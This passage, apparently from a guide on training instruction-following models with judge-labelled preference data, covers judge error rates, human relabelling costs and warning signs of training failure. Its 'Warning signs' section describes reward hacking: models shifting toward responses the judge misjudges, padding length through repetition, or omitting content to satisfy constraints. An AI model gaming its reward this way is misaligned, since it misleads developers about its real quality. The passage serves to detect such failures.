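People also need to label fresh responses from each trained model, because the judge's error rates may change. Suppose a model follows 75% of its constraints before and after training, and the judge has s = 0.95 throughout. Before training, the judge detects 65% of violations (t = 0.65) and reports 80% compliance. If training replaces violations that the judge detects with kinds it tends to miss, t might fall to 0.35. The judge would then report 87.5% compliance, a false gain of 7.5 points. Correcting both scores with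 the old values of s and t would make the false gain larger.

Human labels are expensive, so the developer can first use programs and the second judge to narrow the candidates to two or three models. Distinguishing 80% compliance from 83% requires people to label roughly 1,400 constraints per model, and more if errors cluster within responses. The same people should separately rate how well each response answers the request. Otherwise the developer would miss the kind of decline in quality that Yoon and colleagues found.

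Programs can check far more responses at almost no cost, but only for constraints they can test. The test set should include some checkable constraint types that were absent from training. If compliance improves only on the types seen in training, the model has learned those formats rather than a broader ability to follow instructions.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a labelling judge whose score rises while human-rated compliance stays flat or falls. This divergence suggests that the model is moving towards responses that the judge misjudges. A constant gap between the two is less worrying because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a judge that is too generous or too harsh by a constant amount can't make its score rise while the true score falls. *Rubric Dropout* also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge passes but a stronger judge rejects. Breaking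 this share down by constraint type shows which types the training judge may be misjudging. A developer who finds such a type should relabel the affected pairs or change the judge, since more training will reinforce the mistake.

Gains that appear only on easily checked constraints suggest that the labels for the other constraints carry little useful signal. They can also mean that the model has learned a narrow skill at the expense of others. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on ComplexBench, which covers several kinds of requirement. After training, scores for format, the category closest to the training constraints, rose in four of their five set-ups. Scores for wording, meaning and usefulness fell in all five. Uneven gains can also be harmless, if the model already did well on the other constraints and had little room to improve. The starting model's scores show whether it did.

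Longer responses often point to a judge that rewards length. The developer can test this by comparing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs, especially in spurious pairs, where length should make no difference. Other rewards can also lengthen responses. When Yoon and colleagues added a reward for text to which the original model assigned high probability, the responses of one 1.7-billion-parameter model grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition. Shorter responses can be a warning too. With the constraint reward alone, the same model's responses shrank to 152 tokens, because leaving out content made the constraints easier to satisfy. Length comparisons work best on instructions that don't limit length.

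A best ε far from the audited value means that the setting is doing something other than correcting the measured flips. For rDPO, a best value well above the audit often points to undertraining, because a larger ε increases the gradients. The developer should try plain DPO with a higher learning rate or another pass over the data before crediting the correction. For cDPO, a high value may mean that the model was overfitting or that the data contains many spurious pairs. If rDPO works best at ε = 0 although people found 10% of the pairs reversed, the errors may be too systematic for a single flip rate, or the harm from growing margins may outweigh the benefit of the correction. Validation labels from the original judge would also move the best ε towards zero.
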